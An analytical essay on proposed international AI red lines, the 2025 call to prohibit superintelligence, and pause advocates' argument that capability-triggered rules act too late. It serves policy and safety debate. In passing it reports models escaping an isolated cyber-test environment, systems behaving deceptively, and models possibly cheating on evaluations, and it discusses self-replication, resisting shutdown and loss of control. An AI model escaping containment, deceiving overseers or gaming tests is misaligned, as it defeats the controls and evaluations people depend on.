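# Are AI red lines too weak? The critique from pause advocates and the calls to prohibit superintelligence

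## What is an AI red line, and how does it differ from a ban on superintelligence?

AI red lines are proposed international prohibitions on particular uses or behaviours of AI that advocates consider too dangerous to permit under any circumstances, such as giving an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Advocates cite the treaties on biological and chemical weapons as precedents. Since 2025, a related campaign has instead asked governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which its organisers define as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Some people support both proposals. Others, chiefly those who want a pause in AI development, think that red lines take effect too late, and set the threshold too high, to prevent a disaster.

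### Uses, behaviours and abilities

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign run by two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, distinguishes use red lines from behaviour red lines. A use red line limits what people may do with AI, such as the rule against delegating nuclear launch to it. A behaviour red line limits what an AI system itself does or can do, and the usual example is a rule that no system may copy itself without human authorisation.

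The same subject can call for limits on both use and behaviour. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight other members of a council on the future of AI use surveillance as their example. The European Union's AI Act limits use by restricting how people may use AI to analyse video. A behaviour red line would instead bind the software, so that an AI agent must not spy on anyone through a webcam, even if spying would help it carry out a legitimate request. A state can punish a person who misuses AI after the event, as it punishes other offences, but for the conduct of machines Russell and colleagues expect a mixture of design requirements beforehand and penalties afterwards. The reason for acting beforehand, according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site,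 is that fines and even criminal penalties cannot deter behaviour that ends in an irreversible loss of human control.

The phrase "does or can do" covers two different rules, one against an act and the other against the ability to perform it. A system might be able to copy itself for months without doing so. Russell's group wrote their line against the act, so a system breaches it by making a copy. The International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing that March, forbids the ability itself, stating that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. It also uses "able to" for serious cyberattacks and for consistently misleading regulators, but on power-seeking it forbids only actions. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing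 Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists uses, behaviours and capabilities as possible subjects of a red line. If somebody tests for the ability, a line against it takes effect earlier than a line against the corresponding act.

Many dangers make poor red lines. Russell and colleagues want the forbidden behaviour to be well defined and measurable, the harm to be severe and plainly unacceptable, and the rule to hold in every country and context. Several of their own candidates fall short of these criteria. Whether a system has given real help with a weapon of mass destruction depends on what the user intends and already knows, and defamation law varies by jurisdiction. The OECD site's post suggests starting from clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable cases, then narrowing the grey area between them. Self-copying suits this method because it consists of identifiable actions,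 but power-seeking is a poor fit because a system may also gain resources, such as extra computing power, to finish a harmless task.

### Thresholds, pauses and prohibitions

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a rule, a safeguard or a halt takes effect. A developer might set one at the point where a model could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. A compute threshold is instead based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which regulators can estimate before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

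Capability thresholds already appear in frontier safety policies, in which developers set out which thresholds call for which safeguards or for a halt. The leading examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* regard these policies as the beginnings of red lines on behaviour, though they want the definitions harmonised and strengthened. Such a policy differs from an international red line mostly in authority, because the company writes the rule, judges whether its model has met it, and can rewrite it.

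A pause is a temporary stop to the training of more capable general-purpose AI, such as the six-month stop that an open letter demanded in March 2023. A conditional pause begins only when a system reaches a stated capability threshold. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, if a model passes the "critical" level of ability in cyber-offence, the company is to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

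A prohibition, or ban, forbids developing superintelligence from the outset. It may include exit conditions, which must be met before it is lifted. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition with two exit conditions. Its press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, lists them as broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in.

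The same law can include both instruments. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026 would pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place. The bill would separately ban superintelligence.

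### Permission by default, or refusal by default

A red line lets developers build until a system does, or becomes able to do, a specific thing. A prohibition on superintelligence forbids work towards it until someone has shown that it would be safe. In practice, the two differ when the evidence about a new model is unclear. A developer under a simple red line can continue, but one under a prohibition has to stop if its next system might be a superintelligence.

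Many proponents of red lines want something stricter than the simple version. The Beijing signatories put the burden on developers to demonstrate convincingly, through rigorous testing or mathematical proof, that their systems will not cross a line. According to the OECD site's post, which takes the same view, a developer who cannot supply a rigorous safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given purpose) must redesign the system. The post adds that the makers of many current systems based on large language models "probably" cannot supply one. A government that strictly enforced this rule would have to take many existing products off the market.

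By comparison, the ban might change little at first. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the October 2025 statement, argues in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that it leaves ordinary AI alone and prohibits only actions with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. He adds that the statement's loudest critics do not expect superintelligence within the next few years, so by their own forecasts a reasonable version of the ban would barely affect AI development during those years. A red line that requires proof in advance could therefore restrict developers more today than a ban on superintelligence. Whether red lines are weak depends a good deal on which kind states would sign.

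Red lines and a ban on superintelligence also cover different systems. A red line against AI control of nuclear launch applies to crude systems as well as brilliant ones, while a ban on superintelligence would not affect the crude ones. Red lines are meant to be permanent, whereas the October 2025 prohibition is written so that it can be lifted. The two approaches nearly overlap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human input. Many researchers expect this to be a route to superintelligence. The Beijing red line would prohibit it without human approval, and Casar told reporters that his bill targets the same process, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams.

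### What counts as superintelligence

In the 2025 debate, "superintelligence" refers to a future kind of AI. The Future of Life Institute describes it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is a very high bar, since a system that beat every living mathematician and programmer but negotiated poorly would not meet it. The description includes no test for whether a system qualifies. "Significantly" and "essentially all" are matters of judgement, and AI abilities grow unevenly, so there may be no day on which a system clearly becomes superintelligent.

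Sanders and Casar define superintelligence differently, as AI that exceeds human performance across "most domains", or that has sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. "Most" is easier to meet than the October description's "essentially all". The disempowerment clause does not depend on human performance at all, so the bill could cover a system with a single catastrophic capability that falls well short of the October description.

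Dean Ball, a policy analyst who opposed the October statement, thought the vagueness mattered. In an exchange recorded by Mowshowitz, Ball said he would have kept quiet about a flat declaration that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to the promise to lift the ban once the technology was safe, because he could not see how existing research would proceed in practice under such a rule. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, answered that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement.

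Tegmark's analogy is a good defence of a public statement, but it works less well for a statute. Inspectors can find out a child's age, but nobody can examine a superintelligence that does not yet exist to see whether it qualifies. A ban has to regulate something measurable instead, such as training compute or the automation of AI research, and most of the argument will then be about how well that substitute tracks the danger.

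### "Super intelligence" as a name for all AI

The word "superintelligence" acquired a second meaning in September 2026. On 22 September President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made intelligence sound fake and that US documents would now say "super" instead (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). A week later he signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), applying the change to federal agencies.

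The law firm Arnold & Porter explains the order's legal effect in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. The new term has the same definition as "artificial intelligence" in an existing federal statute, so it covers spam filters as well as the most advanced models. The order changes no statute and places no duty on private parties. It gives the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a new statutory definition, which only Congress could adopt. According to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat*, Trump also claimed in a social media post that the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term mandatory, but he didn't explain for whom.

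As a result, "Super Intelligence" in US government documents since that September means AI of any kind unless the context shows otherwise, whereas the campaigns and the Sanders–Casar bill use "superintelligence" for the far more capable systems they want to forbid. The government's site, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, has a statement that the country is "in a race for Super Intelligence" above links to a school competition and a programme of AI for science. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on the day of the order, concerns internal controls and audits for the frontier models they are training and deploying now. Spelling does not reliably show which meaning is intended. Common Dreams printed Trump's promise to the UN that "we will only encourage superintelligence" as one word, and judged that he did not know the technical sense.

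### From the pause letter to the two calls of 2025

The current campaigns grew out of a series of short public documents. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for an immediate pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Elon Musk signed it. Mowshowitz declined to sign but was glad at the time that the letter existed. He now says he was wrong to be glad, because opponents have spent years using it to mock anyone who warns about advanced AI, whether or not that person ever wanted a pause.

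In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation, took the opposite approach and published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, but it did not commit them to any law, regulation or other action.

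Scientists meeting in Beijing in March 2024 added some of the detail missing from that sentence. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) names the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among the participants, and the Beijing Academy of AI as a partner. The group proposed five red lines: against autonomous replication or improvement, power-seeking, assistance with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks that do serious damage, and deception of designers or regulators about any of these. They also wanted governments to register models and training runs above set compute or capability thresholds.

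Two months later, at the AI summit in Seoul, 20 technology organisations voluntarily pledged to publish thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be "deemed intolerable", unless adequately mitigated. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a parallel statement on identifying such thresholds. The pledge's language is similar to that used in Beijing, but its rule is looser because each company chooses its own thresholds and may exceed them once it judges its mitigations adequate.

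The Global Call of 22 September 2025 turned back to governments, asking them to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 but leaving open what those lines should be. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* pointed out that many of its signatories had also signed the Beijing statement. Bengio, Hinton and Russell signed both the Global Call and the superintelligence statement that followed in October. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, is listed among the Global Call's supporting organisations.

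## What does the Global Call for AI Red Lines ask for, and why does it name no specific line?

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and to make those lines "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". It wants them to build on existing international frameworks and promises companies have already made, and to hold every provider of advanced AI to the same thresholds. It warns that AI could soon far surpass human abilities, worsening dangers that range from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment. It adds that some systems have already behaved deceptively, and that many experts expect meaningful control to become increasingly difficult.

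The demand for shared thresholds comes from a worry about the voluntary pledge that companies made in Seoul in 2024. When the organisers announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, they wrote that nothing stopped Meta, xAI or anyone else from setting thresholds too high or setting none. They expected the more careful companies to lose ground to the less careful ones without common rules.

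The campaign's organisers are the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley (*Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025)). Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the call at the UN on 22 September 2025. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, the director of CeSIA, said that if nations could not yet agree on what they wanted to do with AI, "they must at least agree on what AI must never do" (HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025)), but the text of the call contains no list of such prohibitions.

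More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed the call at launch, including ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. By July 2026 the organisers counted more than 300 people and 90 organisations. The former presidents Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia signed, as did the economist Joseph Stiglitz and the actor Stephen Fry. Several signatories work for companies that red lines would bind, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation. Transformer noted at the time of the launch that the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had not signed.

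The signatories endorsed only the call's four paragraphs. The organisers put their examples of possible lines in a separate list of frequently asked questions (FAQ), where they warn that the answers may not reflect every signatory's views and say that the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines". They leave the definition of the lines to talks between scientists and diplomats.

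### The ten examples

In September 2025, the FAQ of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* gave eight examples. By July 2026 it included two more, on children and on persuasion. The table shows what each example would forbid and at what stage.

| Example | What it would forbid | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| **Use red lines** | | |
| Nuclear command | Handing launch authority or critical command decisions to AI | Use |
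| Autonomous weapons | Weapons that kill without meaningful human control and clear accountability | Deployment and use |
| Surveillance | Social scoring and mass surveillance | Use |
| Impersonation | Systems that deceive users into thinking they are dealing with a human | Deployment and use |
| Children's safety | Generating sexual abuse material; hidden or manipulative interactions with minors | Use |
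| Persuasion | Systems more persuasive than human experts that people use to manipulate large populations | Deployment |
| **Behaviour red lines** | | |
| Cyberattack | Uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure | Release |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Systems that facilitate the development of such weapons | Deployment |
| Self-replication | Systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation | Development and deployment |
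| Termination | Systems that nobody can immediately shut down once people lose meaningful control of them | Development |

None of the six use lines would stop anyone from building a more capable system. Even the line on persuasion, which mentions an ability beyond that of human experts, applies only if somebody also uses the system to manipulate large populations. A company could therefore sell a superhumanly persuasive chatbot as long as nobody used it that way. Some of the use lines already have political backing. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, and in 2021 all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance.

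The organisers describe behaviour lines as limits on what AI systems can do, yet they wrote two of the four as limits on what companies may release. A developer could build an agent able to shut down a power grid and run it internally without breaking the example line on cyberattacks. But a system can do damage before anyone releases it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation, including one unreleased model, had escaped their isolated environment by exploiting an unknown flaw in third-party software. The phrase "uncontrolled release" more naturally describes a company's decision to publish a system than an escape, though a court might apply it to both.

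Only the lines on self-replication and termination would stop development. They are also the only two that bear on superintelligence, which the examples never mention. A reader of the launch post asked whether a line against superintelligence wouldn't be the most important one, and whether the organisers had avoided the subject to win signatures. Segerie replied that a line against the precursors of such a system is also desirable, and that the call included the line on self-improvement for this reason.

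The protection that line gives depends on the words "without explicit human authorization". The same reader pointed out that laboratories already use AI to write code, help design hardware and evaluate other models. If the line applied only to fully autonomous improvement, a person could satisfy the rule by approving each step without examining it, which might hardly slow the process. The organisers trace their example to the Beijing statement of 2024, but their version covers only systems that can "significantly" improve themselves. It also drops the Beijing requirement that humans assist in the work, so a company could move a long way towards superintelligence without crossing the line, as long as a person authorised it.

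The termination line would be harder to satisfy. It comes from the Universal Guidelines for AI, a 2018 civil-society document that obliges operators to shut down any system over which they can no longer ensure human control. The campaign turned this duty to switch a system off into a ban on building one that cannot be switched off. In principle, that would rule out any superintelligence able to prevent its own shutdown, but the practical effect depends on who bears the burden of proof. If developers must show in advance that they could always stop a system, they may be unable to build anything near superintelligence. If regulators must instead show that developers could not stop it, the evidence may arrive only when an attempted shutdown fails. Promises to have shutdown mechanisms have since become common. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (Stanciuc,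 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral made this promise when they signed President Macron's Paris Call in November 2026, though CeSIA complained that the document had no teeth.

### Who would enforce the lines

The organisers expect enforcement on three levels. An international treaty would harmonise the rules, so a company could not escape them by moving to a laxer country. National governments would write the treaty into their own law, license advanced AI systems, require safety audits and punish violations severely. An international technical body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would develop standard audits and independently check that systems comply. The organisers think the existing network of national AI safety and security institutes is well placed to help with the checking.

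Licensing would go further than most of the examples, because developers would need permission in advance. A government that licensed the development of advanced systems as well as their release could use licensing to hold back superintelligence, even if none of its red lines mentioned it.

The verification body is the weakest part of the plan as it stands, because the plan doesn't yet define what auditors would measure. A reader of the launch post objected to the organisers' use of the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent, because it provided poorly for verification and the Soviet Union did not comply with it. Segerie agreed that this was a known difficulty and said it was why the campaign stressed enforcement and verification. The 2026 edition of the FAQ cites a better precedent, the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors oversaw the destruction of every declared stockpile,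 more than 72,000 tonnes. Those inspectors knew what to count, but nobody can inspect for "significant" self-improvement until somebody has decided how much is significant.

The 2026 edition also cites the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 as evidence that determined middle powers can produce binding rules without the largest military powers. This is encouraging for landmines or autonomous weapons, but much less so for AI self-improvement, because the leading developers are American and Chinese. A treaty that neither country joined could restrict what those companies sold abroad but would do little to limit what they built at home.

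David Manheim, another LessWrong contributor, thinks that drawing lines without enforcement can do harm. He wrote that red lines are great "if, and only if, they have force behind them", and illustrated what happens without it with an old joke, in which reservoir managers respond to low water by moving the "Do Not Drink Below This Line" sign five feet down and calling it restructuring the baseline.

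The call also doesn't match its organisers' timetable. The signatories ask for operational lines with working enforcement by the end of 2026. The steps in the FAQ lead only to a UN General Assembly resolution by that date inviting negotiations, or to a joint statement by willing ministers launching negotiations on a binding treaty. The treaty meant to enforce the lines would therefore still have to be written after the deadline. The organisers chose 2026 partly because forecasters' median date for AI systems able to replicate and spread across the internet was 2027.

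### The dispute over vagueness

The UN Security Council debated AI in the week of the launch. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie reported in *Charbel-Raphaël's Shortform*, his running notes on LessWrong, that almost all Council members favoured regulation or red lines of some kind. The LessWrong user habryka replied that he was on the whole glad about the project, but that none of the lines looked very red to him and he found it confusing for a call for red lines to propose no concrete one.

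Habryka's first example was a line that Secretary-General António Guterres had given the Council, that AI must never lower the barriers to acquiring prohibited weapons. Habryka thought AI had obviously crossed this line already, because current systems gave at least a little help to somebody planning a biological weapon. He asked whether Guterres therefore wanted to ban all AI development immediately. Segerie answered that Guterres's line was not the campaign's, and agreed that some proposed lines were useless or worse than useless.

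But the campaign's own example has the same defect, so habryka's objection stands on weapons. The example would forbid deploying systems that "facilitate" the development of weapons of mass destruction, without specifying how much help counts. In the same FAQ, the organisers report that leading companies rate the biological misuse risk of their newest models as medium or high. Six months before the launch, Russell and his colleagues at the World Economic Forum had conceded that such a line was hard to define.

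The objection works less well against red lines on how AI is used. Habryka observed that people already use AI for mass surveillance and that many systems already impersonate humans. But a rule can still be meaningful when people break it, and every state has laws that some of its citizens break. Habryka took a red line to be a clear threshold whose crossing leads to drastic action. That is the right test for a rule about an AI system's abilities, but a rule about nuclear command doesn't need such a threshold, since either a human or a machine holds the launch authority.

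The two men were closer to agreement on abilities. Habryka saw no natural place to draw a line on self-replication, because models keep getting better at the relevant tests. One reason, according to a comment on *Smokey, This is not 'Nam*, another LessWrong post, is that AI improves in many small steps and unevenly across tasks. A system can therefore master the benchmarks while remaining far from an existential danger, and no single step stands out as the place to stop.

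Segerie accepted that there was a grey area but said this was no reason to avoid choosing a threshold. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation work with a maximum chance of catastrophe, such as one in 10,000 a year, and he said he would not care if the figure were ten times higher or lower. He wanted some threshold beyond which people take special care, add safeguards or stop. He also thought the treaty could leave the measurements to a technical body, which could revise them as the science advanced.

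He is right that an arbitrary number can work, as speed limits show. The comparison with nuclear power is weaker on measurement, because engineers can estimate how often a reactor will fail from tests of its parts and long operating experience, while AI developers have no comparable method for estimating the chance that a new model will cause a catastrophe. The post on the OECD's site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, accepts that developers may not yet know how to meet the standard, and compares them with a would-be nuclear operator without a reliable enough design.

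Segerie also showed that a red line on AI abilities can be fairly precise. He quoted OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which the company is to halt development if AI speeds up its research so much that a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace lasts several months. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could check whether the company had reached this threshold, though the threshold may be far too high.

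### Would a specific line have sunk the call?

Segerie gave two reasons for leaving specific lines out of the text. The first was diplomatic, as he thought including one would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project". The organisers left out the word "extinction" for a similar reason, because they expected it to stop most heads of state and organisations from signing. They wrote of losing meaningful human control instead, because they had learned from early approaches to signatories that policymakers found this more concrete.

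We can't know how the campaign would have gone with a different text, and the other evidence is mixed. Eminent researchers will sign specific prohibitions, as the Beijing statement shows, but politicians may be more cautious. In September 2026, 22 political leaders endorsed a call for control of the most advanced AI models. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), they too left open the technical thresholds that would trigger intervention. Segerie's judgement is plausible for the coalition he wanted, which included former presidents.

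Segerie's second reason was that the core team was too unsure how to word the various lines, and he thought that some versions would do more harm than good. In the comments on the launch post, one reader noted that some ordinary optimisation programs contain entities that copy themselves, and that engineers design some industrial control systems never to turn off, so the lines on replication and termination might cover harmless software. Others answered that people can cut the power to such systems, and that copying inside a program is quite different from spreading across the internet. A good drafter could write that distinction into a treaty, but every line would need similar work.

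This is a sound reason not to rush, but it is hard to reconcile with the deadline. Segerie recalled that some of his colleagues had expected to finish the project within ten days of the French AI summit in February 2025. The project took until September and still produced no agreed line. Governments, which have more at stake and less expertise, then had 15 months to agree on several.

Habryka's broader complaint was that the call could mean almost anything. He rewrote it as a call for "good AI governance" by the end of 2026, and invented three lines in the style of the FAQ, forbidding AI that threatens many jobs, AI that communicates inaccuracies and AI that takes water from communities short of it. He considered all three terrible policies, but said he could find no principle in the campaign's materials that would exclude them. Segerie replied that the call named the risks and sought an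 international agreement with hard prohibitions, whereas a weaker law might only require companies to run tests. He also thought the 300 media mentions so far were "already pretty good", even if the policy never came about.

Segerie's description distinguishes the call from ordinary regulation but does not specify which prohibitions the signatories want, and on this point habryka is more persuasive. By the end of the exchange he was much less confident that the campaign was a good idea, because he expected conflict once people discovered that they had signed up to different things. The list of signatories makes such conflict plausible. PauseAI and OpenAI's chief scientist both support "clear and verifiable red lines", but it would be surprising if they agreed on one that required OpenAI to stop.

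Segerie told habryka that the campaign was moving on to concrete lines, and that he had run a workshop on them that same day. By the middle of 2026 the organisers had held six workshops in five countries. At one of them, the yearly Athens Roundtable, held in London, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed how to arrive at measurable and enforceable thresholds. The Future Society concluded from it that reports of AI incidents could supply the evidence needed for thresholds. The organisers say that the same six subjects came up independently at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. But the same campaign convened all six workshops, so the subjects may not have come up independently, and a list of subjects does not specify where the lines should be.

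The example on cyberattacks has changed most since the launch. In 2025 it was a single sentence about agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure. The 2026 version covers, at a minimum, tools that let novices steal login details on a mass scale, agents that can carry out every stage of an attack on well-defended infrastructure without help, and the discovery and exploitation of unknown software flaws faster than defenders can repair them. A regulator could test for the last of these by comparing how long an AI system takes to exploit a new flaw with how long the software's owners take to fix it. This is much closer to the clear trigger that habryka wanted, but the organisers still use the phrase "uncontrolled release" without defining it.

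## Why do pause advocates say that red lines are triggered too late?

Pause advocates say that red lines on what AI systems can do are triggered too late. Examples include a ban on systems that can copy themselves or help a novice build a weapon, and the similar thresholds in companies' frontier safety policies. Such a rule has no effect until some system can do what it prohibits, or nearly can, so developers reach the line only after the dangerous ability or event already exists. Pause advocates think the delay that follows could be fatal. Their objection doesn't apply to most red lines on how AI is used, because governments can comply with those from the first day.

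Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, wrote in *AI pause: the case for ASAP* (2026) that "we can't pause on a dime", because braking takes time and the danger grows meanwhile. She added that nobody can tell how dangerous the newest models are, and that waiting until people are confident of the danger means starting very late. Manheim wrote in *Smokey, This is not 'Nam* (February 2026) that people had assumed an ability would appear, everyone would notice and something would change. Instead, Manheim saw "an argument about definitions after deployment".

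The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants a worldwide halt, applies the same reasoning to superintelligence. MIRI's leaders Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that preparations cannot wait until a superintelligence is already trying to kill people.

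### Where the time goes

The delay begins during training. Developers train a model on a great deal of material and discover most of its abilities afterwards, so an ability can exist for some time before anyone looks for it. The length of the delay depends on how often the developer runs tests. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to test at least every time effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold. An ability that appeared just after one round of tests could go unnoticed until the next.

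The company can also use the model internally before the public hears of it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, says that METR's report of 5 November described three unreleased models. One had finished training in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. Employees estimated that the most capable one made them about 12 times as productive. People are poor judges of their own productivity, but the answers show that staff were relying on a model no outsider could use. A red line against deployment or release would not cover such a model unless its drafters had defined those words to include internal use. Internal use is also where AI can do most to speed up the building of its successor.

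Testing models is slow, and METR cannot test them all. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the thousand or so runs in one of its evaluations should take a day, but they take at least one or two weeks because equipment breaks and people have to check whether the model cheated. In May 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models for which it had no published figure.

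A test result can go out of date while the testers are still writing it up. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and later received a newer version. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that the newer version completed both of its simulated attacks on company networks, including one that no model had completed before. Tests can also understate what a model can do, and AISI says its own cyber tests do.

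Someone then has to confirm what the tests mean. In a February 2025 talk, *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Chris Painter, explained that developers mostly defend their models by arguing that the models can't do the dangerous thing. They give a model harder and harder tasks until it fails some. Painter warned that this was becoming difficult, because METR had spent months devising research tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, and models already did about as well on them as people do in their first two hours.

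A year later, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had scored too well on most of the company's automated tests of autonomy for them to rule anything out. In a passage that a reader of Manheim's post quoted, the company said it had then asked 16 of its technical staff whether three months of further work could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought the model was good enough already. Anthropic went back to the five who had said yes, concluded that each had either misread the threshold or grown more pessimistic on reflection, and reported a count of zero out of 16. The reader objected that nobody had questioned the other eleven again. Anthropic may well have been right, but it expected such judgements to become "substantially more ambiguous", and a rule that depends on them will take effect only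 when the people asked agree.

Outsiders can then dispute the finding. Manheim cites a LessWrong debate about whether AI had crossed the line on self-replication, which became an argument over what counts as self-replication and barely addressed what should now change. Setting a numerical threshold does not prevent such disputes, as with Anthropic's threshold for AI research. The company drew the line where its AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Luisa Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that in August 2026 the company said it did not believe its models had reached that line. METR then estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

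According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. But METR thought the true speed-up could be between 1.3 and 3 times, and the threshold is 2. A sceptic could also argue that the fifth of the speed-up METR did not attribute to AI shouldn't count. Anthropic had redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so nobody outside the company could determine whether it had crossed the threshold.

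The last step is the response itself, and some companies would need time just to put their own safeguards in place. Painter mentioned developers with fewer than 30 employees, one of which might have to take everyone off research to build the required security. Governments usually take longer. A commenter on Grace's post listed what an international pause would need: public and political support, detailed proposals for matters such as tracking chips, a first round of negotiations, probably a second after the first fails, and then an agreement that takes effect two years later. The commenter thought advocates had already spent several years on the first two.

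Others on the same page thought this too gloomy. One pointed to the recent US controls on Fable, an Anthropic model, as evidence that Washington can act quickly. This commenter supposed that telling the large American laboratories to stop, and working out the details later, would achieve about 80% of a proper pause, though an arrangement with China would take longer. Another reader replied that halting public release while development continues is "in many ways worse than useless". Both can be right, because a government that wants to can order a few domestic companies to stop within weeks, but nobody has shown that several governments can agree to do so within a year.

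### How far ability can overshoot the trigger

The delay matters because AI ability can keep growing while the response takes effect. Suppose that ability doubles every d months and that the response takes L months from when a model meets the trigger. By the time the response takes hold, ability is 2^(L/d) times the trigger level. If doubling takes four months and the response takes twelve, ability doubles three times and reaches eight times the trigger level. To stop a system short of some dangerous level, a government would then have to set the trigger at one eighth of that level.

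Recent measurements suggest that one kind of AI ability, the length of tasks a model can complete, doubles roughly every four months. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon doubled about every seven months since 2019, every 131 days among models released since 2023 and every 89 days among those released since 2024. AISI uses an 80% success rate instead, and estimated doubling times of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks and 4.7 months for its own cyber tasks. Both AISI figures leave out Claude Mythos Preview, which did better than the trend predicted.

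The table gives the overshoot for three doubling times and three lengths of response.

| Ability doubles every | Response takes 3 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 times | 16 times | 256 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| 7 months | 1.3 times | 3.3 times | 11 times |

This is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes steady exponential growth and uses task length as a measure of danger, which is a large assumption. A model that can do eight times as much unsupervised work may be no more dangerous, or it may have gained the one skill an attacker lacked. My weakest assumption is the twelve months, which is too long for an order to a single company and probably too short for a treaty.

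Suppose governments decided that no AI should be able to carry out a software job that takes a skilled person a month, or about 160 working hours. To allow for an eightfold overshoot, they would have to set the trigger at 20 hours. But in May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so it could not have said with confidence whether a model had reached the trigger. Measurement was still a problem in November, when METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

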